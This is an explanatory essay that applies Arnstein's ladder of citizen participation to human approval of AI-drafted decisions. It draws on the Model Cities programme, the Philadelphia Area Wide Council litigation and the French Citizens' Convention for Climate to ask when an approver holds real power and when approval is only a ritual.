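# Tokenism and Real Power in Human Approval of AI-Made Decisions: Applying Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation

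## Arnstein's ladder and the human approval step

The ladder of citizen participation ranks eight ways in which governments involve the public in their decisions, according to how much power each gives citizens over the outcome. It comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes in the United States. Arnstein objected that officials used the word "participation" for very different arrangements, from letting residents run a programme to letting them sign a form.

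A similar doubt applies to AI systems that draft a letter, a purchase or a plan and need a person's approval before it takes effect. That person may have real power over the result or may only be going through a ritual. Arnstein wrote about city halls, but her test of how far participants can change what happens also applies to software.

### Arnstein and the Model Cities programme

Arnstein (1930–1997) came to the subject through government work. According to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*, she was a caseworker in the juvenile courts of Alameda County, California, then ran community relations for a hospital that was fighting segregation, and later fought segregated healthcare from inside the federal health department. She also spent a year at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as chief adviser on citizen participation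 in its Model Cities programme. Congress had created Model Cities in 1966 to renew both the buildings and the social services of poor urban neighbourhoods. About 150 cities took part, and each was to spend a year writing a plan and five years carrying it out. The money went through a city agency under the elected city council. HUD's standards required that citizens have "clear and direct access to the decision-making process". Many mayors thought this allowed them to keep residents in an advisory role, and Arnstein agreed that it did.

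Arnstein's own definition of citizen participation is much more demanding. She called it "a categorical term for citizen power", meaning a redistribution of power that lets people excluded from politics and the economy help to set goals, allocate tax money, run programmes and share out contracts. Without that redistribution, participation lets the powerholders (the people or bodies that decide unless others can stop or replace the decision) claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit. To illustrate this, Arnstein reprinted a 1968 French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate" but replaces the last form with "they profit".

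### The eight rungs

The ladder has three bands. On the two lowest rungs, which Arnstein called non-participation, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the people they invite. Rungs 3 to 5 are tokenism, where people hear and speak, and on rung 5 advise, but cannot ensure that officials act on their views. Rungs 6 to 8 are citizen power, which ranges from sharing the decision to controlling it.

| Rung | What happens | One of Arnstein's examples |
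|---|---|---|
| **Non-participation** | | |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on powerless committees to win their support | Neighbourhood councils sign a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service centre, unaware that it will only refer residents to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat powerlessness as a fault in the powerless | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and the local anti-poverty board invites him to child-care classes |
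| **Tokenism** | | |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, from officials to citizens | In Providence, an official answers an objection about where playgrounds will go with a technical lecture on land costs |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and give no assurance that these will affect the decision | In New Haven, officials ask 300 residents for a show of hands on each part of a proposal already written |
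| 5. Placation | Citizens get seats or an advisory role, and the powerholders keep the right to decide | Model Cities committees advise without limit, and officials judge whether the advice is feasible |
| **Citizen power** | | |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and powerholders negotiate and share the decision | A residents' organisation in Philadelphia wins five of the eleven seats on the policy committee |
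| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold the dominant say over a plan or programme | A corporation set up by residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven writes the whole Model Cities plan |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens govern a programme or institution and manage it | A board based in Harlem runs a metal foundry and prepares to open two supermarkets |

In Providence, the city proposed six playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, with four of them in the white district. When several black representatives objected, the official replied with costs per square foot, an explanation that most of the residents plainly did not follow. Federal observers could see that the available money would have paid for a fairer layout, but the residents still endorsed the city's proposal. The people who raised their hands in New Haven and the people who signed for the service centre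 also agreed to what was proposed. Assent occurs on several of the lowest rungs, so a person's agreement to a plan is weak evidence of how much power they had over it.

Arnstein did not claim much precision for the ladder. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the "have-nots" nor the powerholders are a single bloc. She also left the obstacles to participation off the ladder, including racism and paternalism among the powerholders and the difficulty the have-nots face in organising a representative and accountable citizens' group. In March 1967 she had circulated an earlier, cruder list inside HUD that ran from "inform" and "consult" up to "neighborhood control". She later added manipulation and therapy as the rungs below informing.

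### The approval step and the town budget

An approval step is a point at which a decision prepared by an AI system takes effect only if a human agrees to it. The drafter is whoever writes the proposal, here the AI system, and the approver is the human who accepts or refuses it. Warnings, logs and reports after the event are not approval steps, because the decision can take effect without a human's agreement.

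*Example: the town budget*

*An invented town has an AI system that drafts its budget each year. The draft covers everything the town spends, from road repairs and library hours to the upkeep of the swimming pool, and it sets the local tax rate. When it is complete it goes to a residents' council. If the council approves the draft, it becomes the budget. If the council does not approve it, the draft has no force.*

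The set-up so far does not specify what happens to the town after a refusal, how long the council has to read the draft, who chose its members or whether anybody could abolish it. These details matter a great deal, but even without them we can distinguish four rights that people often treat as one when they say that humans "have a say" or "stay in control".

- The right to be heard. The council can tell the drafter, or the people who run it, what residents want. Nobody has to act on it.
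- The right to refuse. The council can stop the draft. When this right comes without any right to write something else in the draft's place, it is a veto.
- The right to amend or propose. The council can move money from roads to libraries, or put forward a budget of its own.
- The right to decide. What the council chooses is the budget, and nobody else's consent is necessary.

Any of these powers can exist without the others. In Arnstein's account, citizens on the Model Cities planning committees could propose as much as they liked but could not stop anything. The Philadelphia residents gained more power, starting with the right to amend. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages and wanted them to endorse it, but after threatening a protest, they replaced its section on citizen participation with their own. The resulting agreement let them initiate plans, review the city's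 plans and delay any plan until the two sides had settled their differences, but federal law left the final decision to the city council.

An approval step by itself gives only the right to refuse. The drafter chose every figure in the budget, and the council could only choose between accepting those figures and facing whatever follows a refusal. The right to refuse is easy to mistake for the right to decide because the budget cannot take effect without the council's approval and will carry the council's name.

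### Ladders that run the other way

Engineers have ladders too, and theirs climb from human control to machine control. The most widely cited comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote operation of undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, which later authors usually give in a shortened form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human takes every decision and action.
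2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, and then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
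10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

Level 5 is the approval step. Level 6 looks almost the same but differs in what happens when the human does nothing. If the residents' council fails to meet one year, the town has no new budget at level 5, but at level 6 it has the machine's budget.

The shortened list also omits details that matter to an approver. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original table, where the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Later versions changed this to "a restricted time to veto", which is much worse for the person holding the veto. The original table's title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one movement of a robot arm. A town budget, by contrast, contains hundreds of choices that an approver must accept or reject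 together.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale for AI agents, software built around AI models that acts on a user's behalf. It defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help with searches or summaries. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can edit the plan directly or take over a task. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads, asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way, and revises its work on request. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan only for information, and turns to the user when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs a signature for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch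 but has no other control.

The step from consultant to approver is the one that matters for the town. A level 3 agent might ask the user what the report should achieve. A level 4 agent has already picked the format and asks the user to confirm it. If the user says no, it offers other formats to choose from. Feng and colleagues consider this suitable for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, but they list preventing "meaningless rubber stamping" by tired or inattentive users as an open problem.

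Other scales rate a system with a human approver as less autonomous. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several, including a four-level scale from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. On that scale, a system that proceeds only if a human approves has "low-action autonomy", one level above a system that only makes recommendations. Both placings can occur within one scheme. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a method for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) adopt the five user roles and count an agent with an approver as medium risk. Yet in their separate scoring table, an agent that needs a human in the loop for every action scores low. The ratings probably differ because the approver at level 4 sees only what the agent brings forward, while a human in the loop for every action sees everything. The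 residents' council falls somewhere between the two, because it votes on the whole budget but only once, at the end.

### Near the bottom or near the top

The approval step is fourth of five on the scale of user roles, just before observer. On that scale, a person whom the agent consults is more involved in the work than one who only approves. Arnstein's order seems to be the reverse. She puts consultation on rung 4, in the middle of tokenism, but a body that can stop a plan might belong well above that, and she mentions citizen vetoes when she describes partnership and delegated power.

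Part of the conflict comes from the word "consult". In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user gives the agent its task, and the agent revises its plan when the user asks. The residents at the New Haven meeting had not given anyone a task, and the officials on stage had no duty to change a line.

The two scales also measure different things. The engineers' scale measures how much of the work the human still does, while Arnstein's measures who can determine the result, and either can change without the other. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" for this reason and replaces it with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a system can score high on both. Johnson and colleagues ask "Who holds the power in this relationship?" when a machine filters the options and the human has no other way of learning what they were,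 even though fetching options seems like humbler work than choosing among them.

The people of the town could be asked to choose between two arrangements. Under the first, the AI system consults the council every month on roads, libraries and the pool, but may disregard everything it says. Under the second, the council hears nothing until it receives the finished budget, which it can then reject. The council does far more work under the first arrangement, but whether it has more power under the second depends on what rejecting the budget can achieve.

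## Where a veto stands on the ladder

Arnstein's ladder has no rung for approval. Residents approve plans on almost every rung, and the act looks much the same each time, with someone presenting a plan and a group saying yes. We therefore cannot judge how much power the residents' council has just from knowing that the town's budget needs its vote.

### One act on several rungs

Arnstein put "rubberstamp" committees on rung 1, manipulation. Her main example came from urban renewal, where city housing officials invited members of the social elite to join Citizen Advisory Committees. Their subcommittees were supposed to protect the rights of black residents, but Arnstein wrote that they "functioned mostly as letterheads", which officials brought out to promote renewal plans. Federal guidelines described the committees' work as information-gathering, public relations and support, so a committee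 that refused a plan would not have been doing its job.

On rung 5, placation, the approvers had more standing but often no more influence. Arnstein quoted a February 1969 report by OSTI, a private firm that the federal government paid to advise residents in Model Cities programmes in the north-east. OSTI found that in most cities the agency's staff made the major planning decisions and policy boards approved them "in a formalistic way", so residents became a "rubber stamp" for other people's plans. In some places residents wrote the plans, but they had so little time and independent technical help that they could produce only very traditional proposals.

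Citizens first get a veto on rung 6, partnership. Arnstein used the word there for the Philadelphia residents' right to hold up a plan until the city had settled its differences with them. On rung 7, delegated power, she described citizens and officials working in separate, parallel groups, with a citizen veto if negotiation fails. She thought this arrangement suited residents who were too bitter about earlier collaboration to plan jointly with city hall.

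No Model City reached rung 8, citizen control, because federal law barred HUD from funding a plan until the elected city council had approved it, however many seats residents held on the bodies below the council. Some citizens' groups, and even their mayors, still talked of citizen control. Like the committees on rung 1, the council voted on plans that other people had written, but its vote came last and could block the funding.

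The residents' council in the invented town could also be on different rungs, even if the budget always needs its approval to take effect. If the mayor picks the council and sends it the AI system's draft on the morning of the vote, its approval belongs on rung 1. If the council meets every month but can only ask the AI system itself to explain the figures, it is probably on rung 5. If it has its own accountant, and a rule obliges the mayor to negotiate over any item the council disputes, it may reach rung 6.

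### What a partnership needs

Arnstein named the conditions under which a partnership works best:

- an organised base of power in the community
- leaders who are accountable to that base
- money to pay those leaders reasonable fees for their time
- technicians, lawyers and community organisers whom the group itself can hire and fire
- ground rules that the two sides have negotiated and that neither can change alone.

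Arnstein wrote that a group with the first four has "some genuine bargaining influence", but only as long as both sides find the partnership useful. The fifth is part of her definition of the rung. Most of the items on the list are forms of support that residents have before any vote.

Few groups had all this. About fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power with residents to any significant degree, and in all but one of them the sharing began with angry demands from residents, who threatened to oppose the city's application for a planning grant and sent delegations to HUD in Washington. The residents had no formal right to stop anything at that stage, but they could embarrass a city that was asking for federal money and had to show that its citizens were taking part.

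In October 1967, HUD had sent the municipal agencies in charge of Model Cities a list of its own, setting out what citizen participation had to include. The circular, City Demonstration Agency (CDA) Letter No. 3, is reproduced in the notes to *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* (1972), one of three rulings by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a lawsuit over the Philadelphia programme. Residents had to have leaders whom the neighbourhood accepted as its representatives. They had to have "sufficient information about any matter to be decided" for long enough to make proposals and respond knowledgeably to other people's. They also needed "the technical capacity for making knowledgeable decisions", which meant professional help in a form they had agreed to. Where poverty kept people away, the city should help with babysitting, transport and payment for sitting on committees.

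This standard overlaps with Arnstein's conditions and adds information and time, but it omits the right to hire and fire experts and does not protect the ground rules. HUD required that residents' views "influence policy, planning and program decisions" but left each city to work out how, and it did not require residents' consent. The standard does not depend on who wrote the proposal, so it would apply equally well to a residents' council reviewing several hundred AI-drafted figures.

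HUD's staff studied the programme in the summer of 1968, and Arnstein summarised their findings more bluntly than HUD's bulletin had. She reported that, in practice, residents were not getting enough information to review the agencies' plans. Some had not even received HUD's official materials. People who went to three to five meetings a week did not know that they could turn down technical help from city employees they distrusted, and most agencies had not considered training residents.

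### The Philadelphia contract

The Area Wide Council (AWC), the residents' organisation in Philadelphia, seemed to meet Arnstein's conditions about as well as any. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*, about 500 neighbourhood representatives voted to form it in April 1967, after the city had drafted its grant application without consulting any of the area's quarter of a million residents. The appeals court later counted about 145 member organisations. Kline and Le Gates (1971), in *Citizen Participation in the Model Cities Program*, add that these included black, Puerto Rican and white groups, and that the AWC set up sixteen neighbourhood branches, called hubs, each with a full-time field worker.

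The AWC also had an income, which Arnstein put at more than $20,000 a month, while Kline and Le Gates give $18,000 at first and $46,000 about seven months later. It used this money to employ its own organisers, planners and other technicians, and to pay its leaders $7 a meeting for their planning work. Besides its five seats on the policy committee, it could send people to any meeting of the city agency's task forces and planning committees. However, its income came from the city, under a contract that ran out on 30 June 1969.

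The contract gave the AWC slightly less than a veto. As Kline and Le Gates describe it, the agency had to negotiate over any disputed plan until both sides accepted a solution. If mediation failed, the mayor made the final decision. The AWC could delay a plan and force the agency to argue for it, but it could not stop a plan the mayor was determined to have. Kline knew the case well because he was one of the lawyers on the AWC's brief in the appeals court.

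The arrangement worked for more than a year. The AWC's leaders told their side in *Maximum Feasible Manipulation*, an article published in the magazine *CITY* in late 1969. The title is a mocking reference to the "maximum feasible participation" that Congress had promised the poor in 1964. In the passages that Kline and Le Gates quote, the leaders recall working nights, weekends and holidays to combine the city's ideas with their own, and trading priorities where the two sides differed. The mayor, James Tate, was also pleased, and said the work had destroyed the myth that a poor community and a city government could not be successful partners.

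On 30 April 1969 the city sent HUD the plan the two sides had agreed on. It named poverty and powerlessness as the area's two basic problems and devoted roughly half of the budget to economic development. Seven new non-profit corporations, including a land bank and a housing developer, would run much of the programme. The AWC would choose most of the directors of four corporations and a large minority of those of the other three.

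### May to July 1969

HUD objected on 27 May. Floyd Hyde, the assistant secretary in charge of Model Cities, wrote to the mayor that the plan relied too heavily on new corporations and involved the city too little. He also objected that the AWC would help run the corporations while remaining the neighbourhood's main representative in planning and evaluating the programme.

HUD called this last point a conflict of interest. The argument was serious, because an organisation that judges its own projects has a reason to judge them kindly. HUD had raised the matter at a February meeting attended by the AWC's director, William Meek. According to a HUD memorandum of 18 April, Meek had agreed not to present a plan that involved the AWC in "extensive program operation". The plan submitted twelve days later gave the AWC control of four boards.

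The way HUD and the city made the change is harder to defend. On 2 June a HUD official, Robert Baida, met Goldie Watson, who ran the programme for the city. No one from the AWC was present. Baida wanted a revised plan within ten days. Watson protested but eventually gave in, and the Third Circuit later remarked that it seemed to be a case of "who pays the piper calls the tune". The judges found no adequate reason for such a short deadline.

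The next day Watson gave the AWC's officers a copy of Hyde's letter and offered to work with them on a reply. The AWC's president was willing, but Meek refused at that point. On 6 June the AWC sent telegrams to Watson and the mayor asking them to postpone the reply until its representatives had met them, if possible on 9 June. Watson sent the reply on 9 June. It limited the AWC to one third of the directors of any corporation and left the rest to Watson or to organisations she chose. Watson wrote in the reply that she had prepared it "without the participation, review or endorsement of the Area-Wide Council".

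HUD accepted the new terms on 3 July and added two of its own. After the first year the AWC could not choose any directors, and none of its members could sit on the corporations' boards. Arnstein's article, which describes the Philadelphia partnership and the residents' veto, appeared the same month.

The AWC's contract had run out by then. The city offered another, worth $540,000 for the year, on condition that the AWC accept the new rules. It refused. The city took a grant of more than $3 million from HUD and began to organise a new citizens' committee, which eventually had 47 members, at least fifteen of them from the AWC. The AWC lost its income and its place in the programme, and its refusal did not stop the city, because the law required citizen participation but not the AWC's in particular.

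Arnstein's condition about ground rules failed first. Arnstein reported that the AWC believed it had enough neighbourhood support to deal with any last-minute objections from the elected city council. But the decisive objection came from HUD, where North Philadelphia had much less influence and policy was changing under the Nixon administration, which had taken office in January. Kline and Le Gates describe a series of directives that gave mayors "ultimate responsibility" for the programme. HUD also limited residents' groups to one third of the board seats of development corporations that received certain Model Cities funds, and restricted new neighbourhood institutions where an existing agency could do the job.

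Federal officials had taken back such powers before. *The Threat to Citizen Participation in Model Cities* (Burke, 1971) describes a 1933 New Deal programme that resettled people from industrial centres on small homesteads. To avoid paternalism from Washington, its director had local corporations, staffed largely by people from each area, govern the projects. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, abolished the corporations in March 1934 after quarrels over procedure. During the Second World War, volunteer boards ran rationing until price control became a major national policy in 1943. Professionals then took over, and the volunteers were left to help police price lists. Burke traces Model Cities to a presidential task force that wanted experts to share power with lay citizens, but also wanted to keep participation within the existing structure of local government, where the mayor and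 the city council had the last word.

### "Not citizen veto or even approval"

The AWC sued HUD and the city in August 1969. The trial court dismissed the case that November, holding that the AWC had no right to sue and would have lost anyway. The judge reasoned that if one citizens' group counted as widespread participation, adding a second could only make it more widespread. This reasoning ignored the AWC's complaint that the city was bringing in other groups to dilute the AWC's influence.

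The AWC won its first appeal in July 1970. In *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* (1970), the Third Circuit held that HUD had broken the Model Cities Act, first by accepting the city's June revision when residents had taken no part in writing it, and then by adding its own terms without consulting them. The judges held that HUD and the city had to consult the AWC about specific major changes even though they already knew its views. But they defined the residents' right narrowly. They wrote that the issue was "not citizen veto or even approval", and that residents were entitled only to take part, to negotiate and to be consulted, and only on decisions that changed the programme's basic strategy.

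In the same ruling, the court noted that the AWC did "not claim to possess a veto" over proposals by the city or HUD. Arnstein credited the residents with a veto that their own lawyers did not ask the court to recognise. Both descriptions make sense in context. Arnstein was describing how the two sides dealt with each other while the city needed the AWC's cooperation, and a disputed plan had to wait then. The lawyers had to say what their clients could enforce. The AWC's contract was with the city and did not bind HUD, and the Act mentioned only "widespread citizen participation". Kline and Le Gates thought it "highly unlikely" that the courts would ever give residents a veto over a government agency.

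The ruling is hard to place on the ladder. The judges required both consultation, which Arnstein classes as tokenism, and negotiation between citizens and powerholders, which marks partnership, but they did not say how far an agency had to go. Kline and Le Gates pointed out that the court had not said whether a city ever needed residents' endorsement, or when it could go ahead with a plan that residents had rejected. They argued that just showing residents a plan before acting on it could not be enough, since this would turn the Act into "a meaningless formality". They hoped that judges would borrow from American labour law, which requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith.

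The victory changed little in Philadelphia. The AWC's lawyer had agreed that the judges need not decide whether everything HUD and the city had done since June 1969 was illegal, so the programme continued with its new committee. In 1971, after a full trial, the lower court ruled against the AWC again. The judge concluded that the AWC cared more about its own welfare than about the Model Cities community.

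The Third Circuit reversed this decision too, because it found nothing in the record to support that view of the AWC's motives. It ordered the AWC's reinstatement and told the city to negotiate a new contract that would not bind the AWC to the illegal changes. It also told HUD and the city to negotiate over every change they had made since 27 May 1969.

The case was back before the Third Circuit later in 1972. In its third opinion, also titled *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* (1972), the court began by observing that "the end appears nowhere in sight". The lower court had reinstated the AWC and ordered the defendants to provide up to $15,000 a month for it to hire staff. But the AWC would not sign the city's contract unless the city removed the clauses that kept it from controlling the corporations, and the city refused. The two sides had reached the same impasse as in June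 1969. The AWC eventually signed to get the money, but maintained that the terms were illegal.

Meanwhile, the AWC had to merge with the committee that had replaced it. That committee wanted its own head to become co-chairman of the combined body, and the AWC refused. The city suggested elections, and the lower court ordered them for a new 56-member board. The AWC admitted it had held no board elections since before May 1969. It wanted to wait, saying elections would keep it from working on the next year's plan. The judges suspected its officers were afraid of losing.

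They upheld the order for elections and settled part of what the first ruling had left open. They wrote that the earlier decisions did not allow the AWC to force HUD to yield by holding out, or make HUD's position on the conflict of interest illegal. HUD had been wrong to impose its rules without consulting the residents, but it could consult them, disagree and keep the same rules.

The dispute over elections also casts doubt on another of Arnstein's conditions. In 1967 the AWC's leaders could cite a meeting of 500 neighbourhood representatives. By 1972 they were resisting a vote by the people they spoke for, which made it harder to treat their refusal of the city's terms as the neighbourhood's.

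### What the lawsuit achieved

The programme went on largely without the AWC. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia calls the 1970 ruling "a pyrrhic victory" because the organisation was already in ruins. It accuses Watson of using the programme for political patronage, but it also says that the AWC's democratic procedures were too slow for the planners and that its hardliners lost it public support by refusing to negotiate. By 1972 the programme faced charges of corruption and nepotism, and HUD threatened to cut off its funding. The next mayor, Frank Rizzo, had it reorganised by an industrial development corporation, which concentrated on keeping existing businesses in the city. One of its projects saved 400 jobs by moving a knitting mill to new premises. Model Cities ended in 1974.

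Scholars disagreed about whose failure this was. The political scientist Donald Horowitz made the lawsuit one of four case studies in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), which argues that courts are badly suited to running social programmes. According to Howard (1978), in *Review of “The Courts and Social Policy,” by Donald L. Horowitz*, Horowitz argued that judges are used to reviewing what an agency has already done and could not control a programme that kept developing between hearings. In that account, street demonstrations finally settled how far citizens would participate. Howard objected that Horowitz had not compared courts with other institutions, which fail in many of the same ways. *Book Reviews* (Wasby and Johnson, 1978) contains a sharper complaint, that Horowitz simply assumed HUD was right and the court was interfering.

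Horowitz's point about timing seems sound whichever side was right. The AWC needed to be involved between 2 and 9 June 1969. The first ruling in its favour came thirteen months later, when another committee was already doing the AWC's job.

### New Haven, Cambridge and Richmond

Residents in some other cities had stronger arrangements than Philadelphia's, at least on paper. Arnstein put New Haven and Cambridge, Massachusetts, on rung 7.

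| | Philadelphia | New Haven | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' seats | 5 of 11 on the policy committee | 11 of 21 on the agency's board | 16 of 24 on the agency's governing body |
| Who writes the plan | The city's agency and the residents, jointly | A residents' corporation | The agency, whose staff the resident-led body can hire and fire |
| Money for residents | $18,000 a month, later $46,000 | $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant | Several months of planning funds for community organising |
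| Residents' power over a plan | To delay it, with a final decision by the mayor | To draft it and outvote everyone else when the board reviews it | To approve it on the governing body and again in a referendum |
| Final approval | City council | City council | City council |

New Haven's residents differed from an ordinary approver mainly in that they also drafted the plan. The corporation used its $110,000 to hire its own planners and consultants, and the board considered the corporation's plan. The corporation's eleven votes then protected the plan from changes by the other ten members. In Philadelphia, the residents could propose and bargain, but they needed at least one vote from the other side to pass anything in committee.

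Cambridge was the only one of the fifteen power-sharing cities where city hall made the first offer. Staff from the city manager's office helped residents draft a local law, which the city council passed unanimously. The law gave the resident-led body power over plans, budgets, contracts and policy, and required a majority of the neighbourhood's residents to approve every Model Cities plan in a referendum. The city council could presumably have repealed the law, but only by an open vote, whereas Philadelphia could end its residents' power by letting a contract run out.

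Plans in all three cities still needed the city council's final approval. Residents of Richmond, California, tried to get around this limit. Their city council agreed to a "counter-veto", which would let citizens answer its final veto with one of their own. Arnstein called the details ambiguous and said the agreement was still untested. It probably could not have produced a funded plan against the council's wishes, because federal law required the council's approval before HUD could pay. At most, it could have given both sides the power to block a plan and a reason to keep negotiating.

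## Consultation and placation: when being heard changes the outcome

Residents in most Model Cities neighbourhoods gained less power than those in Philadelphia, New Haven or Cambridge. Arnstein put the vast majority of the programmes on the placation rung or below. Residents in these programmes answered surveys, attended hearings and sat on advisory committees, but city officials decided what to do with their views.

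Arnstein classed consultation and placation as tokenism. She wrote that officials who only consult cite the number of people who came to the meeting or returned the questionnaire as evidence of participation. Under placation, citizens "begin to have some degree of influence", but the other members of a board can easily outvote a few hand-picked poor people.

Arnstein also thought that consultation often produced poor information. Surveys repeatedly found that poor housewives most wanted tot-lots, small playgrounds where young children could play safely. But most of the women did not know what else they could ask for, and hoped that a small request might at least get them something useful. She suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

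Part of Arnstein's claim is true by definition. If nothing obliges officials to act on advice, the people who give it cannot ensure that it has any effect. Whether officials act on it anyway is an empirical question, and Arnstein had only scattered examples as evidence. Researchers have since followed hundreds of proposals from the meeting to the result.

### What officials do with proposals

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studied 39 participatory processes that local authorities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. Some were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum. Others were strategic planning exercises, standing advisory councils or one-off consultations. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process and, in 2014, used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out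 what had become of them. They did not count a council's formal acceptance as implementation, because some councils accept proposals and then do nothing. After removing cases in which key informants contradicted each other, they had 571 proposals.

The authorities carried out 36% of the proposals in full and about 32% in part or in a changed form, and rejected or abandoned the rest. A council might change a proposal by running an activity only at weekends when residents wanted it on weekdays, or by building a facility in another part of town. In 36 of the 39 processes, the authority carried out at least one proposal in full.

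These results are much better than "window-dressing", Arnstein's term for consultation on its own. But the authorities were more likely to implement some kinds of proposals than others. Font and colleagues estimated how several features of a proposal, or of the process that produced it, affected its chance of full implementation.

| Feature | Chance if present | Chance if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
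| The proposal challenges existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| The proposal is expensive | 24% | 49% |
| Money is available from outside the municipality | 49% | 31% |
| The process is a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |
| The process has facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 45% | 24% |

Support from the people in charge mattered most. The town's size, wealth and past experience with participation made no detectable difference. Font and colleagues think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if no resident had asked for them, so the share of proposals that a council carries out overstates residents' influence. The 17% in the first row is a better guide to what residents can achieve when officials are reluctant, though even that figure includes proposals that either the politicians or the civil servants supported.

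The sample probably also makes the authorities look more responsive than they are. Badly run processes often leave no records, officials supplied much of the information, and most of the proposals were small. Font and colleagues expect authorities to comply less when residents ask for more controversial things.

Participatory budgets did best among the types of process. The authority sets the money aside before residents choose how to spend it, and some of those residents often go on to monitor the work. Councils that run participatory budgets may be more willing to listen anyway, so the difference does not prove that the advance commitment caused the better results, though it fits Arnstein's view that people need some assurance before they speak.

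### A promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, publicly gave such an assurance in April 2019. He had spent months dealing with the Yellow Vests, a protest movement that began over a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures that its supporters thought unfair to the poor. He announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 randomly chosen people would work out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight to the government for action. In return, the citizens had to produce texts ready to become law.

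*“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what about 30 researchers saw at the convention. The citizens had far more help than any Model Cities committee. They met for seven sessions over nine months, received €84 a day each, and could consult 19 technical experts and six legal ones. The convention cost €6.7 million. The organisers chose the five themes and influenced how the citizens discussed them, but the citizens made their own choices and even took the carbon tax off the agenda. In June 2020 they approved 149 measures, including compulsory renovation of buildings and a new crime of ecocide. They voted down only one, a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28.

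A week later Macron said he would support 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the Constitution. The government then rewrote the proposals as its own bill. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, reports that many were dropped or weakened in negotiations between ministers, lobbyists and citizens. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the published bill contained about 40% of the proposals. The government itself estimated that its measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, suspected that even this was too optimistic.

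Observers have counted the results several times. The campaigning organisation European Alternatives published a tally two years after the convention, and the most recent count is in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025).

| Count | Adopted unchanged | Changed or adopted in part | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
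| European Alternatives, after two years | 12% (18 measures) | 70% (105 measures) | 17% (26 measures) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The counts differ partly because of their dates. Courant was writing before parliament had passed the law, and governments can take up a proposal years later. The counts may also have distinguished changed proposals from rejected ones in different ways. In all three, though, only a small minority of the measures were adopted unchanged. The 2025 figure for full and partial adoption, 71%, is close to the Spanish figure of 68%, even though no Spanish council had made a promise like Macron's.

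Averchenkova and colleagues still consider the convention more influential than people generally assume. Some of its recommendations were not part of the established political debate before the citizens took them up, so the government was doing more than approving its own plans. But the government was selective, much as the Spanish councils were. It preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals.

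When the citizens met again in February 2021, they gave the government's follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them gave zero on question after question, regardless of what the official advisers had reported about progress, which suggests a protest vote. The citizens gave 7.6 out of 10 when asked how far citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life, so their anger was mainly at the government's response.

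Part of the trouble was that the two sides could read the promise differently. The citizens' assembly, the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, took "without filter" to mean that nobody would reword or adapt its proposals. Macron could keep his promise to pass them on, but he could not promise that parliament would vote for them. The bill drew more than 7,000 amendments in the National Assembly alone.

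A referendum might have got around parliament. The citizens considered holding one on the technical measures that the lawyers thought suitable, but a majority voted against it. Courant reports that some of them later regretted this, and thinks voters would have approved almost everything. Giraudet and colleagues, however, found that the convention won little support among the wider public. The citizens did want a referendum on the Constitution, but the president could not get the parliamentary backing to hold it.

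The promise still had some value because it gave the citizens a public standard for judging the government. Without it, a grade of 3.3 would not have embarrassed the government. But the citizens could not enforce the promise. Giraudet and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance, and in detail, how they will follow up on an assembly's proposals. They point to Ireland, where three referendums followed citizens' assemblies and voters agreed with the assembly in two of them.

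### Advice not to go ahead

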